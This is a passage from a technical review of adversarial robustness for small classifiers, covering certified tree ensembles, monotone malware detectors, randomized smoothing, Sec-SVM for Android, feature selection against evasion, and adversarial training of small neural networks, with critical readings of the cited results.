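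The designer adds up the sizes of the changes for an $\ell_1$ budget, takes the square root of the sum of their squares for $\ell_2$, and counts only the largest for $\ell_\infty$. Suppose there are five trees, the three smallest changes are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2, and the budget is 2. The attacker needs 2.3 under $\ell_1$ and fails, but needs only about 1.4 under $\ell_2$ and succeeds. The computation time grows only as $N+m\log m$ for $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total.

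To train the model, Calzavara and colleagues start from an ordinary random forest, an ensemble of trees trained on random samples of the data, and try to select trees that satisfy the condition. Selecting a given number of such trees is NP-hard, and in their data every pair of trees clashed, because trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on the most useful features. Their algorithm therefore picks the tree with the fewest clashes, pushes the clashing thresholds apart by random amounts, and repeats. This can fail, and splitting the features among several groups of trees makes failure less likely but gives each tree fewer features to use.

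They tested it on REWEMA (6,271 malicious and harmless files), Webspam (350,000 examples) and two image tasks. The table gives percentages for forests of 101 trees of depth six under the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget in each test. Robust accuracy is given as a range where the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs.

| Data | Budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
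|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| REWEMA malware | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The restriction reduces accuracy only a little on images but a lot on the two security tasks. On Webspam, it lowers clean accuracy by nine points and raises robust accuracy by one, a trade few designers would accept. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread forests relied less on some of the features that were most useful to ordinary forests. In such cases, a smaller ensemble may be the better choice. With 25 trees of depth four, the large-spread forest for Webspam had 89% clean accuracy and 85% robust accuracy under the same attack, both higher than with 101 trees. Larger forests have more thresholds that must be pushed apart. On the digits, though, the larger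 forest was clearly more robust.

These budgets are also small. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.015 allows about 33 trees to use it, but the budget of 0.3 in Andriushchenko and Hein's digit tests would allow only two.

Checking is much faster. For the digits, Calzavara and colleagues' verifier took 129 seconds for the whole test set of about 4,200 images and used less than 1 GB of memory. SILVA, a verifier for ordinary tree ensembles, took 22,220 seconds with a limit of two minutes per image and left 168 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes settled only two more. The designer runs the verifier before deployment, so it doesn't slow down a phone's decisions.

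Popular methods such as gradient boosting add up the trees' scores instead of counting votes, so an attacker gains more from changing some trees' outputs than others. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, prove that large-spread boosted ensembles are still easy to check for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because the attacker can use the full budget on every tree at once. For other norms, the check again involves a knapsack problem and is NP-hard. They give an algorithm for this case that is fast in practice, but its running time depends on the size of the numbers involved.

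### Giving each tree its own features

A gap between thresholds does not protect against a sparse attack that moves one feature past several thresholds at once. The trees must not share features if they are to resist such attacks. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) divides the features into separate groups and trains each tree on one group.

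Checking an input can then be as simple as counting votes. Suppose 11 trees vote 9 to 2 that a file is malicious. Each changed feature affects one tree, so it flips at most one vote. After three changes the vote is at worst 6 to 5 and the file is still flagged, so three changes are certified harmless. Four changes could make the vote 5 to 6. They might not succeed if some of the trees can't be flipped by changing a single feature, but the vote count alone can't rule out that they will.

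Spreading weight evenly across features protects a linear classifier from sparse attacks in much the same way, by limiting the effect of any one change. The disjoint trees may need less computation, since 11 trees of depth four use at most 44 features for any one decision. But each tree has to be reasonably accurate using only its own group of features. The designer needs at least $2b+1$ groups to guarantee that $b$ changes leave most of the trees untouched, and no tree can use a combination of features that spans two groups.

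Marcuzzi (2019), in *Robust Tree Ensemble against Adversarial Examples*, compared this method with random forests under attacks on two features. The method's accuracy under attack was higher by 7 percentage points on breast cancer data, 59 on spam and 61 on wine. Its advantage was smaller over the random subspace method, which trains each tree on a random subset of features that may overlap with the others, at 2, 8 and 10 points respectively. Most of the improvement over random forests therefore comes from making trees rely on different features. Keeping those features strictly separate adds a smaller improvement and provides the certificate. Marcuzzi's faster bounds on robust accuracy were within 2% of the true value on the cancer and wine data when the attacker could change one feature, but 8% off on spam.

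### Detectors that can't be fooled by added content

Many malware authors can add content to a file more easily than they can remove it, and a monotone classifier exploits this. Its score never falls when a feature value rises, so an attacker who can only raise feature values can't evade it, however many they raise. The designer doesn't need to assume a limit on the size of the attack or run a verifier. A linear classifier without negative weights is already monotone, so monotonicity need not add computation to each decision.

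The guarantee depends on the features as much as on the classifier. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives the example of the proportion of a file made up of one byte value. If it is 10%, adding enough other bytes to double the file's length lowers it to 5%. *Against All Odds* (2020) likewise warns that normalizing features can let an attacker lower the suspicious ones by adding others. Counts avoid this problem because additions can't lower them. Even with counts, though, monotonicity gives no protection if the attacker can delete or encrypt the suspicious code.

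The drawback of a monotone classifier is that it can't use harmless features as evidence that a file is safe. Suppose a messaging app and a piece of malware both send text messages, but only the app has a screen for reading them. An ordinary classifier can use the screen to distinguish the two, but a monotone classifier with no other evidence against the malware can't flag the malware without also flagging the app.

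According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonicity reduced the temporal detection rate of Incer and colleagues' malware classifier by 13%. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from Kaspersky Lab, reports some loss of accuracy on complete logs of a program's behaviour. But the monotone model's score can only rise as a running program adds lines to its log, so the detector never withdraws an alarm, and analysts can see which event triggered it.

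Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, find that the leading attacks they considered never evaded monotone detectors, but that these detectors often lost a significant amount of clean performance. They propose a detector that treats an app as a set of features and combines them by taking a maximum instead of a sum. In a sum, three harmless features that each score $-1$ cancel a malicious one that scores $3$. The maximum can't fall below $3$, whatever the attacker adds. With this design, only the last stage of the classifier has to be monotone.

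Designers can also reduce the drawbacks of provably robust models by relying on them less or by requiring weaker guarantees. *Against All Odds* combines a monotone model, a detector with more features, and a set of malware signatures. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* requires robustness to insertions only for malicious files. It also considers weaker guarantees based on a PDF's tree of objects, such as robustness to any insertions in all but one of the 42 main branches.

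*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably processed features, so monotonicity itself doesn't have to reduce detection. But the processing could be as complex as the robust classifier, since that classifier's own output is a feature that attackers can't lower. The paper's framework, ERDALT, tries to learn the processing together with a monotone classifier, and the device would have to run both.

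### Certificates for small neural networks

Exact verification is NP-hard for neural networks too, so researchers usually compute bounds instead. Interval bound propagation takes the range of values the attacker can give each input feature and computes the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest for any other, the input is certified. This is fast, but the ranges grow too wide unless training keeps them narrow.

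Randomized smoothing certifies a network's robustness without analyzing its internals. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and takes a majority vote. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein called it the only scalable certification method, although its certificates were good mainly for $\ell_2$ attacks.

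A small device may struggle to run the network on enough noisy copies of each input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard certificate covers $\ell_2$ attacks of size up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The device can only estimate $p$ from a sample. At 99.9% confidence, ten unanimous votes show only that $p$ is above 0.501, which certifies almost no radius. A hundred unanimous votes certify a radius of $1.5\sigma$, and a thousand certify about $2.5\sigma$. If the network takes 10 milliseconds per run, a thousand runs take ten seconds and use as much computation as one run of a network a thousand times as large.

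Certifying test inputs in advance saves only some of this computation. An attacker who uses the whole certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so a small sample gives an almost random result. If the designer accepts a guarantee over only half of a $2.5\sigma$ radius, at least 89% of the noisy copies will be labelled correctly. A vote of 11 copies then goes wrong on only about one input in 2,000, but it still takes 11 times the computation of an ordinary decision.

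A certificate for a large network does not cover the pruned or quantized version that the phone runs. Most studies measure the compressed network's robustness by attacking it. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) instead trains a network so that its compressed versions can be certified. Its method, CACTUS, prunes a copy of the current network by a random amount for each batch of training data. It adds up the ordinary loss and a loss based on interval bounds for both the full and the pruned network, then adjusts the weights they share. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS trains against the small shift in the weights that raises the loss most. If the allowed shift is at least as large as the rounding error, this worst case covers the quantized network, but CACTUS finds that worst case only approximately.

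The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (eight grey levels out of 255). SABR is a certified training method that does not account for compression. CACTUS used one network for the pruning tests and another for quantization.

| Network | SABR, clean | SABR, certified | CACTUS, clean | CACTUS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trained for pruning | 52.4 | 35.1 | 52.0 | 34.8 |
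| 70% of weights removed from each layer | 50.0 | 31.7 | 51.9 | 32.5 |
| 70% removed as whole filters or neurons | 46.2 | 22.4 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| 8-bit integers | 42.2 | 1.1 | 49.4 | 28.8 |

Removing individual weights does little harm to either method, and the 0.7-point difference in certified accuracy is smaller than the variation between training runs. CACTUS helps much more when pruning removes whole filters, the kind of pruning that saves time on ordinary hardware. However, NRSLoss, which takes the stability of neurons into account when pruning, had slightly higher certified accuracy than CACTUS in several tests, including 30.6% with 70% pruning here.

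For 8-bit integers, Xu and Singh report that CACTUS gains 7.2 points in clean accuracy and 8.06 in certified accuracy, but the first gain is over SABR and the second is over QA-IBP, a method designed for quantized networks. SABR's drop in certified accuracy from 35.1% to 12.1% with 16-bit floating-point numbers also needs checking, because these numbers normally keep about three significant digits and the rounding seems too slight to explain the loss.

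Training took 416 minutes for pruning and 365 for quantization, compared with 296 for SABR. A network trained only for pruning dropped to 21.6% certified accuracy when quantized to 8 bits. A network trained for both reached 27.5% when quantized to 8 bits and 31.2% when 70% pruned.

The network is also not very small. Its layer sizes imply about 17 million weights, so 5 million remain after 70% pruning. At 99% pruning, certified accuracy was 8.5%, below the 10% achieved by always predicting the same class, since the ten classes are equally common. At 90% pruning, certified accuracy was 22.3% and clean accuracy was 38.2%. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees of depth four had 25.3% certified and 41.5% clean accuracy on the same task with the same attack budget, although trees that compare single pixels with thresholds are poorly suited to photographs.

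## Tests on spam, PDF and Android malware filters

A certificate covers only the attacks its designer defined in advance, so researchers also test simple filters by attacking them. Up to 2017, they worked mostly on linear filters, first for spam and then for PDF files and Android apps. Much of that work was based on a rule of thumb that no single feature should have too much weight.

### Even weights by averaging

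Globerson and Roweis explained in 2006 that a classifier fails if it depends heavily on a feature that was reliable in training but later behaves differently or disappears. Ordinary regularization spreads the weight across features somewhat, but they considered it too generic. They proposed a training method based on a game against an opponent who deletes features.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, looked for heuristic ways to even out the weights of a linear classifier. Biggio and his co-authors tried two standard techniques for training many classifiers on one data set. Bagging gives each classifier a random sample of the training examples, and the random subspace method gives each a random subset of the features.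 Both techniques then average the classifiers' scores.

For linear classifiers the averaging adds nothing to the work of a decision, because the average of $T$ linear scores is itself a linear score:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w_t\cdot x+b_t\big)=\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\Big)\cdot x+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}b_t .$$

The designer averages the models' weights once and deploys a single classifier. Training fifty models takes about fifty times as long as training one, but the averaged classifier takes no longer to run than a single model.

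Suppose two words nearly always appear together in spam, and training gives the first a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 0. If many filters are then trained, each on a random half of the vocabulary, about a quarter of them include both words and give them the same weights as before. Another quarter include only the first word and give it 4, a quarter include only the second and give it 4, and the rest include neither and rely on different words. Averaged over all the filters, the two weights are 2 and 1, and some weight has moved to the rest of the vocabulary.

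A drawback of this method is that the device has to extract every feature, because the averaged filter has a weight for each feature that any of its members used. If 50 members each use a random half of the features, the chance that none of them uses a given feature is about one in a quadrillion.

In *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010), the same researchers, Biggio, Fumera and Roli, used spam to test whether the two techniques make weights more uniform and linear filters more robust. They claimed only "some hints" that the approach could be useful.

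In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020, first published in a journal in 2016), Zhang, Chan and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 examples each. For each classifier, they computed the evenness of the weights and the hardness of evasion, which is the average number of features an attacker has to change to get a malicious input through. The two had almost no correlation. The researchers suggest that evenness by itself is a poor guide to hardness of evasion because it ignores the data.

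The earlier eight-feature filter with equal weights shows that equally even filters can differ in robustness. An attacker has to remove four features to evade it, but two would be enough if its bias were $-7$ instead of $-5$. The 200 classifiers were also trained in the same way, so they probably differed little in evenness, which would hide a relation between evenness and robustness that appears when training methods are compared. The result is therefore a reason not to rank similar filters by evenness, but it is weaker evidence on whether a designer should aim for even weights.

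### Spam and PDF filters with sparse weights

Demontis, Russu and colleagues used real files to test the dual-norm argument about when even weights are best. Their emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam messages. They built a vocabulary from the earliest 5,000 messages and kept the 200 words most informative about the label. Their PDF collection had about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files. They described each file by how often each of 114 keywords occurs in it. Each keyword names an action that an object in the file performs.

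The researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples at random from each collection, trained on half and tested on the other half. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. They compared linear SVMs with five penalties under perfect-knowledge attacks. An attacker could add or remove any word in a spam email but could only add keywords to a PDF, up to the highest count seen in training.

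The detection rate of the SVM with the $\ell_\infty$ penalty fell most slowly as the attacker changed more features, as the theory predicts for a sparse attack. The octagonal SVM was somewhat less secure but had far sparser weights. Demontis, Russu and colleagues describe the loss of security as marginal and recommend the octagonal penalty where computation at test time is critical.

However, they measured detection over all false-alarm rates up to 10%, and a mail filter that discards one legitimate message in ten is useless. Each test set had only about 250 legitimate emails, too few to measure a stricter rate well, since 1% of 250 is two or three messages. Russu ran a larger spam test with 2,500 messages of each class and set the threshold at 1% false alarms. The $\ell_\infty$ penalty was again much more secure than the standard SVM against attackers who changed up to 15 words, so the ranking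 of those two doesn't depend on the lenient threshold.

Neither filter was large enough to need sparse weights. Two hundred four-byte weights occupy only 800 bytes, and a device has to split the email into words whether it looks up 200 of them or 50. The experiments show that a designer can trade security for sparsity at a reasonable rate, but they don't include a device on which doing so would have been worthwhile.

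### Sec-SVM, a hardened Android detector

Demontis, Melis and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Drebin, the linear Android detector that runs on the phone. They wanted to keep it light and easy to train on large data sets, so they ruled out nonlinear classifiers and changed only how training sets the weights. Their Secure SVM, or Sec-SVM, solves the standard SVM problem with a limit on every weight:

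$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\big(y_i g(x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\mathrm{lb}}\le w_k\le w^{\mathrm{ub}}\ \text{for every feature }k .$$

Here $h$ is the hinge loss and $C$ sets how much errors count. The limits form a box around zero and have almost the same effect as an added $\ell_\infty$ penalty. When the box is small, many weights end up exactly at the upper or lower limit.

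Training uses projected gradient descent. Each step takes a random batch of apps and changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. It then resets any weight outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. The procedure repeats this with smaller and smaller steps until the loss barely changes. Clipping the weights takes almost no time, so training takes about as long as it does for an ordinary SVM.

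Choosing the limits takes more computation because the designer has to simulate attacks. Demontis, Melis and colleagues tried three upper limits (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and three lower ones ($-0.1$, $-0.5$ and $-1$). For each pair, they added the clean detection rate to 0.01 times the average detection rate under attack. Since a detection rate can't exceed 1, the attack term adds at most 0.01. A pair whose clean detection rate was more than one percentage point below another pair's therefore couldn't have the highest total, however secure it was.

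The data set held 121,329 legitimate and 5,615 malicious apps. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as legitimate if none did. Leaving out apps flagged by one to four scanners probably makes the task easier than it is in practice. Drebin's feature extraction produced more than a million features. Demontis, Melis and colleagues kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and legitimate apps, and found that this hardly affected accuracy.

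In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 randomly chosen apps, gave the simulated attacker another 30,000 to build a substitute classifier, and tested on the remaining 67,000 or so. They compared Sec-SVM with the ordinary SVM that Drebin uses and with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the examples and half the features.

Without an attack, the averaged SVM did best, detecting over 96% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were slightly behind. In the perfect-knowledge attack, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after fifteen changes. That is 7.5 times as many changes, though Demontis, Melis and colleagues call it an improvement of about ten times.

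The weights account for most of the difference. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the most damaging single change lowers Sec-SVM's score one fifth as much as it lowers the ordinary SVM's. Averaging therefore makes the weights more even on this task, but less than limiting them directly does.

Sec-SVM also left attackers little to gain from adding harmless-looking features, because cross-validation led to a higher limit on the weights that count as evidence of malware than on those that count as evidence of innocence. The attacker has to remove suspicious features instead, which is harder to do without breaking the app, since many of them are common in malware because malware needs them. In these tests, the attacker also couldn't remove anything declared in the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions,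 which supplied about 3,000 of the 10,000 features.

#### Attackers who know less

An attacker who had to train a substitute classifier needed more changes to do the same damage, and Sec-SVM kept its advantage. Demontis, Melis and colleagues also simulated mimicry, in which the attacker knows only the features and makes malware resemble legitimate apps. Mimicry was less efficient, but after many changes it produced malicious apps with almost the same features as legitimate ones. No classifier of any size can separate two apps with the same features, so at that point the designer needs different features.

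Tools that disguise code without targeting a particular detector lowered detection much less. Demontis, Melis and colleagues applied seven settings of a commercial obfuscator to about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections. At a 1% false alarm rate, every classifier still detected at least 90% of the disguised apps. Some of the original apps were also in the main data set, so this was only partly a test on new malware.

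#### What the phone pays for even weights

Demontis, Melis and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and sparsity, since Sec-SVM needs many redundant features. This trade-off is mild on a phone, where 10,000 four-byte weights take 40 kB. The slow step in Drebin is disassembling the app, and a sparse classifier also requires this step unless it uses no features from the code.

One classifier in this experiment, a Sec-SVM restricted to the manifest, could run on a phone without disassembling the app. The restriction was meant as a security measure, because attackers can't easily remove manifest features. But the classifier detected significantly less malware than the others even without an attack. Leaving out the code is the only simplification in the experiment that would save a phone much time, but it also reduces detection the most.

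### What dropping features does to security

A designer who can't use all the features usually keeps those that give the best accuracy on unaltered data. Zhang and colleagues review earlier findings that this can make evasion easier. In the toy spam filter with two words that indicate spam, for example, this method keeps only one of them, so the spammer has to change one word instead of two.

Zhang and colleagues add security to the selection criterion. For a given number of features $m$, they look for the subset $\theta$ that maximizes

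$$G(\theta)+\lambda S(\theta),$$

where $G$ is clean accuracy, $S$ is the hardness of evasion and $\lambda$ sets how much security counts. Their procedure builds up the subset one feature at a time. It tries adding each unused feature, retrains the classifier, attacks it to estimate $S$, and keeps the feature with the best total. A second version starts with all the features and removes them one by one.

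In the toy example, suppose the procedure has already chosen one telltale word. Adding the other raises $S$ from 1 to 2, while adding an irrelevant word leaves it at 1. Zhang and colleagues divide $S$ by the largest value among the candidates, which gives 1 for the telltale word and 0.5 for the irrelevant one. Clean accuracy is 1 either way, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the totals are $1+0.5=1.5$ and $1+0.25=1.25$, and the procedure picks the telltale word.

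They tested this on the TREC emails with a linear SVM. Starting from 500 words, they selected subsets of every size and attacked the resulting filters with up to 20 word changes per message. They trained on 2,500 messages, tested on another 2,500 and repeated the experiment five times. At sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, the two selection methods didn't differ significantly on unaltered mail at a 1% false-alarm rate. Under attack, the filters chosen with the security term detected significantly more spam at every size.

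A spammer who knew the selected words could still evade the filters almost every time by changing up to 20 words, even after training a substitute filter on only 500 messages.

For PDF malware, Zhang and colleagues trained a nonlinear SVM on 500 files, comparing subsets of 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords chosen from 114. The attacker could add up to 50 keyword occurrences. The security term again helped on average, but results varied so much between the ten runs that few differences were statistically significant against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Against an attacker with limited knowledge, the differences were significant for the three smaller subsets, except when the attacker could add three or fewer keywords.

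The method mostly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones. This attacker can only add keywords, so such features are hard to exploit, for the same reason that monotone classifiers resist additions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a designer could prefer these features without simulating attacks.

That shortcut would save a lot of training. To choose 100 words out of 500, the procedure evaluates about 45,000 candidate subsets, and it trains and attacks a classifier five times for each of them in cross-validation. The deployed filter still runs as fast as any other filter with 100 words. But a spam filter needs new words as spam changes, and a designer who reselects them every week would have to repeat all this training each time.

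### When attackers substitute one feature for another

Counting changed features also doesn't account for how similar the features are, and spammers often replace a feature with a similar one, such as a word with a synonym or a misspelling. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) shows that reducing the number of features is especially harmful against such attackers. For example, if a filter checks for "cheap" but its designer has dropped "inexpensive" to save memory, a spammer can replace "cheap" with "inexpensive" and keep the meaning of the message.

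One of their remedies is to group interchangeable features under a single weight, such as one for "any word that means cheap", so that replacing one member of the group with another does not change the filter's score. This reduces the number of weights without making it easier to evade the filter by substitution, but the device still has to extract every feature in the group. The designer also has to know which features are interchangeable, and spammers will look for substitutes that are missing from the group.

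Li and Vorobeychik's more general method combines a model of the attacker with an $\ell_1$ penalty, so training drops features only when a simpler classifier justifies the loss of security. Training requires solving mixed-integer linear programs, the kind of problem that makes tree ensembles hard to check. Like Zhang and colleagues, Li and Vorobeychik move the computation from the device to the training stage.

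### Kernel machines

The methods so far keep the classifier linear. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks*, looked for a secure nonlinear SVM that takes no more computation than an ordinary one. A kernel SVM compares the input with stored training examples $x_i$ and gives it the score

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)+b,$$

where $k$ measures similarity, and the weight $\alpha_i$ is positive for malicious examples, negative for legitimate ones and zero for examples that training doesn't need. They consider two kernels that shrink towards zero with distance. The Laplacian kernel is $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_1)$, and the Gaussian or RBF kernel is $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2)$. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity fades.

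An input far from every training example has a score close to $b$. If $b$ is positive, the classifier flags anything unfamiliar, so an attacker has to make malware resemble legitimate files. A linear classifier can't flag everything unfamiliar, because its flat boundary can't enclose the legitimate files.

Russu's thesis gives the reasoning behind the choice of kernel. It recommends the Laplacian kernel against sparse attacks and the RBF kernel against dense $\ell_2$ attacks, so that the similarity measure matches the attacker's budget. It also recommends a smaller $\gamma$, which makes the score change more slowly, and different error costs for the two classes. The argument rests on an upper bound for the drop in the score:

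$$g(x)-g(x')\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)\Big(1-e^{-\gamma\|x'-x\|_p^p}\Big),$$

with $p=1$ for the Laplacian kernel and $p=2$ for the RBF kernel.

This bound doesn't hold in general. It accounts for malware moving away from known malicious examples, but not for malware moving towards legitimate ones. For example, suppose there is one example of each class, far apart, with $\alpha$ equal to 1 for the malicious one and $-1$ for the legitimate one. If the attacker turns a copy of the malicious example into a copy of the legitimate one, the score falls by almost 2, but the formula allows a fall of only about 1. The derivation for the RBF kernel also applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't obey it. The recommendations are therefore better understood as heuristics, though Russu and colleagues report that their tests on spam and PDF malware agree with them.

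Their goal of adding no computation is also relative to other kernel SVMs. With 500 training files and 114 features, a kernel SVM may compare up to 57,000 pairs of numbers for one decision, while a linear classifier needs 114 multiplications. Dropping features saves more computation in the kernel SVM, because it uses each feature in every comparison with a training file. With 23 keywords, it would compare at most 11,500 pairs.

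Russu extends the idea of enclosing legitimate files to random forests. His system combines a forest with an SVM trained only on legitimate files, and a third classifier decides based on their outputs. This helps against attackers who add legitimate content to malicious files, but the device has to run three models.

### From feature vectors to working apps

The attacks on Sec-SVM changed lists of features and didn't produce altered apps. Demontis, Melis and colleagues argue that this favours the attacker. Adding features to code that never runs is easy, but a scanner could ignore such code, and changing code that does run can crash the app. They expected an attacker to find it very difficult to make many changes without a mistake, so they considered a classifier that takes fifteen changes to evade much safer than one that takes two.

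Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They required that an altered app keep its malicious behaviour, look plausible and survive simple attempts to remove the alterations. Their automated attack inserted pieces of legitimate apps into malware and evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM's more even weights made the attack harder by requiring larger alterations, but the attack could make these automatically.

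The result weakens the case for measuring the attacker's effort by counting features. Inserting a piece of a real app adds many features at once, only some of which help the attacker. If one insertion adds ten useful features, an attacker may need only two insertions to make fifteen changes, and Sec-SVM's advantage of 7.5 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1.

If attackers can only add content, the designer could make Sec-SVM monotone by setting the lower limit on its weights to zero. Demontis, Melis and colleagues tried three lower limits, all negative, so they did not test this case. The monotone version would need no more computation than Sec-SVM, but would probably perform somewhat worse when not under attack, as monotone detectors often do. Herzog and colleagues' 2026 detector is also monotone but uses a more flexible model.

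### Malware that changes over time

All of these experiments used training and test sets randomly split from the same collection. A filter in use has to classify files newer than anything it was trained on. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *TESSERACT* that random splits make Android classifiers, including Drebin, look better than they are, because the training data then include apps as new as the test apps or newer.

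A classifier that spreads its weight evenly over many features loses little when one of them goes out of date, which was part of Globerson and Roweis's original argument. But 3,777 of the 10,000 features in the Sec-SVM experiment were network addresses found in the apps' code, and malware authors can abandon an address as soon as someone blocks it. If many of these addresses go out of use together, a classifier that relies on all of them may lose much of its evidence.

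Demontis, Melis and colleagues also recommend frequent retraining, but to make the weights harder for attackers to learn. A linear classifier suits this because it trains quickly and a phone can download 40 kB of new weights in a moment. To measure how much security the updates restore, a researcher would have to train on apps up to a certain date, alter malware that appeared later, and repeat the attack after each update.

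## Tests of small neural networks trained to be robust

A small neural network can learn combinations of features that a linear filter can't, and it may still fit on a phone. Most of what researchers know about the robustness of such networks comes from tests on photographs. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, ships and trucks, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255.

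### The experiment that made capacity an issue

Adversarial training gave neural networks little protection until Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a stronger attack in the training loop. Earlier work had used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once, by the whole budget, in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps of this kind:

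$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(f_w(x^t),y)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image back within the budget if a step has left it.

Mądry and colleagues then varied the size of the network. Their smallest network for handwritten digits had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 neurons. (A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.) They kept doubling these numbers to make larger networks. The smallest networks could learn the digits from unaltered images, but after training against PGD with a budget of 0.3, they gave every image the same label.

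The loss function explains why training might settle on such a useless answer. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3, whatever the attacker does, while one that is confidently wrong on altered images has a much higher loss. A network too small to classify altered images correctly therefore gets a lower loss by ignoring the image.

Bubeck and Sellke compared these digit tests with their law of robustness. The layer sizes imply that the smallest network has about 13,000 weights and that the sharp rise in robust accuracy at about 200,000 parameters corresponds to the network with 8 and 16 filters. A network with 32 and 64 filters, which has about 3 million weights, reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack.

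Part of that success came from the first layer, which had learned the very simple operation of comparing pixels with thresholds, much like the rounding in Nakkiran's example. The thresholds also made the network harder to test. PGD found almost no successful $\ell_2$ attacks on it, even with large budgets, but the network was much easier to evade with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet, a network in which some connections skip layers, with a version ten times as wide. Widening every layer tenfold multiplies the number of weights by about 100, from roughly half a million to 46 million. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the narrow network first.

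| Training images | Unaltered test images | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7 / 95.2 | 27.5 / 32.7 | 0.8 / 3.5 |
| Altered by FGSM | 87.4 / 90.3 | 90.9 / 95.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Altered by PGD | 79.4 / 87.3 | 51.7 / 56.1 | 43.7 / 45.8 |

The second row shows the danger of using a weak attack to save training time. Neither network had any robustness to PGD, but both did better on images altered by FGSM than on unaltered ones, which suggests they had learned to recognize traces of FGSM.

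With PGD training, the wider network gained almost eight points of clean accuracy but only two points of robust accuracy. Its main advantage was on the training images, where its average loss under attack was 0.02, compared with 1.11 for the narrower network. It classified nearly all the altered training images correctly but misclassified more than half of the altered test images. Mądry and colleagues concluded that capacity is crucial for robustness, but their CIFAR-10 results support this much better for fitting the training data than for classifying new images.

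### How much of the gap is size

Later studies mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack, supplemented by attacks designed for particular defences. AutoAttack usually finds successful alterations more often than PGD does, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Mądry and colleagues.

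Many of these studies also use a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss is

$$L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The first term rewards the right label on the unaltered image, and the second penalizes any change in the answer under attack. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance.

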